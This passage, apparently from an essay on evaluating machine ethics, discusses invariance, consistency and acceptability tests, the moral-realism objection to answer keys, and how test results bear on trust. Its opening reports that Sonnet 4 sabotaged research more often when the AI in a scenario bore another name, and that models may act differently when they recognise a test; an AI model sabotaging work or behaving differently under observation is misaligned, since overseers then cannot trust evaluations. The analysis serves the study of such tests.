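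A model can score well on one version of a scenario and worse on a slightly different one. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name doesn't affect whether sabotage is wrong, so the model failed an invariance test, and a tester who used only Claude's name would have underestimated the problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are taking a test.

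### Do ethics tests assume that there are moral facts?

LaCroix and Luccioni also object to the answer keys that ethics benchmarks use to score responses to a set of cases. They argue that a high score can show that a machine is ethical only if the key records moral facts. Researchers who build benchmarks therefore assume that such facts exist and that people can know them. This is moral realism, which many philosophers reject. Emotivists, for instance, think moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Error theorists think all moral claims are false because nothing in the world makes them true.

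Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose who should die in unavoidable car accidents. A carmaker whose software matched the average choice could advertise its cars as more ethical than a competitor's. But this match would show only that the software agreed with the players, not that cars ought to do what the players say.

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the reply that a vision program can learn to recognise unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures in the unicorn test are real and that people largely agree on what a unicorn looks like. If there are no moral facts, data about people's opinions cannot be accurate data about morality.

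A better reply is that a test can be worth passing even if people invented its standard. Driving on the left is only a convention in Britain, but examiners there are right to fail people who don't follow it. Similarly, a hospital can require a machine to respect patients' refusals without first settling whether moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that researchers could benchmark social conventions, but object that researchers claim to measure something else. Their argument therefore counts against the carmaker's advertisement more than against the test. The carmaker could honestly report how often its software agreed with the players, and say who the players were.

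The objection also has less force against tests without an answer key. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring whether a system meets certain structural conditions for moral competence before anyone decides which moral views it should have. Internal consistency tests don't need moral facts either. But the paperclip maximiser passes them, so a designer who wants to exclude it must add a standard with some moral content.

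The significance of passing an acceptability test depends on which account of morality is correct. For a realist, passing is evidence that the machine's verdicts are true, but only to the extent that the testers' judgements are reliable. If everyone in a society approved of slavery, a machine that classed it as acceptable would pass that society's test even though its verdict was false.

Constructivists think that moral truths exist but depend on people's attitudes. On one version, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Agreeing with such a set would then make a verdict right, rather than just being evidence that it is right. But a procedure can agree with 3,000 judgements and still disagree with what people would believe after full reflection. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out, this view also allows torture to be wrong for one person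 and not for another. Passing the tests would then count only for people whose beliefs resemble the testers'.

Philosophers often count constructivism as a form of anti-realism. For other anti-realists, such as emotivists and error theorists, a pass shows only that the machine's verdicts match certain attitudes or conventions. They can still have strong reasons to want that match. For example, a parent who thinks the sentence "cruelty is wrong" merely expresses a feeling can still refuse to leave a child with a cruel robot.

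Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that reflective equilibrium may be most useful for understanding one's moral views and justifying them to others. Designers can use test results this way whatever they think about moral facts. If a patient complains about a verdict, the designers can explain which principle produced it, which similar cases they considered and why they rejected the alternatives.

### What each test contributes to trust

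The tests bear in different ways on the four conditions that, according to D’Alessandro, limit how much people can trust a machine's moral verdict:

| Condition | Internal consistency | Invariance | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are right | Excludes contradictory rules | Excludes rules that depend on irrelevant details | Gives evidence as good as the testers' judgements |
| Training instilled them | Contradictions suggest it failed, if the rules are consistent | Changed verdicts suggest it failed | Gives evidence about cases unlike the training examples |
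| The machine applies them correctly | Can reveal two incompatible applications | Can reveal that it misreads cases | Catches only mistakes that lead to unacceptable verdicts |
| Its approximations are good | Misses a shortcut that is always wrong in the same way | Misses a shortcut that is equally wrong in every version | Helps only if the cases are hard enough to need the shortcut |

A failed test often does not show which condition is false. If the machine tells a surgeon to operate on a patient who has refused, it may have a bad rule about consent, or it may have missed the word "refused". A machine can also pass because two mistakes cancel out, as when it has a bad rule but misreads the case and so gives the right answer.

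Some evaluations also fail to measure what their users need to know. *Position* (2026), a paper on tests of AI moral reasoning, finds that researchers often test a model's values as a substitute for testing how well it handles moral norms. For example, a model might rank honesty above kindness in a questionnaire and still fail to notice that leaving out a side effect would deceive a patient.

Testers can check an approximation without any moral judgement if they can also run the full procedure. Suppose a machine has to choose the order in which to treat patients, and uses the shortcut "treat whoever is most likely to die first". With five patients there are 120 possible orders, so a program can compare them all and check whether the shortcut finds the best one. With 20 patients there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, too many to compare, so testers have to assume that the shortcut works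 about as well as it did in the small cases.

The 66% figure for all four conditions holding, given 90% confidence in each, assumes the conditions are independent. They may not be, because a careless developer is more likely to get several of them wrong. Without that assumption, the figure could range from 60% (if no two conditions ever fail together) to 90% (if all four always fail together).

More testing can raise some of these numbers more easily than others. If better training and thorough checks raised confidence in each of the last three conditions to 99%, the combined confidence would still be only about 87%. Even 100% confidence in those three could not raise it above 90%, which is the confidence that the rules are right. Testers can raise that 90% only by finding better moral evidence, such as judgements from people whose errors are likely to be independent.

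Confidence should also fall when a machine that has passed every test returns a shocking verdict. Suppose designers are 66% confident that a machine meets all four conditions, and it then recommends ending humanity. They think that a machine that met the conditions would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of recommending this, and one that did not would have a one-in-a-hundred chance. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the machine should drop to

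(0.66 × 0.001) / (0.66 × 0.001 + 0.34 × 0.01) ≈ 16%.

D'Alessandro reaches the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that if a supposedly moral machine threatens people with extinction, it is at least as reasonable for them to doubt its alignment as to doubt their own judgement that extinction would be bad.
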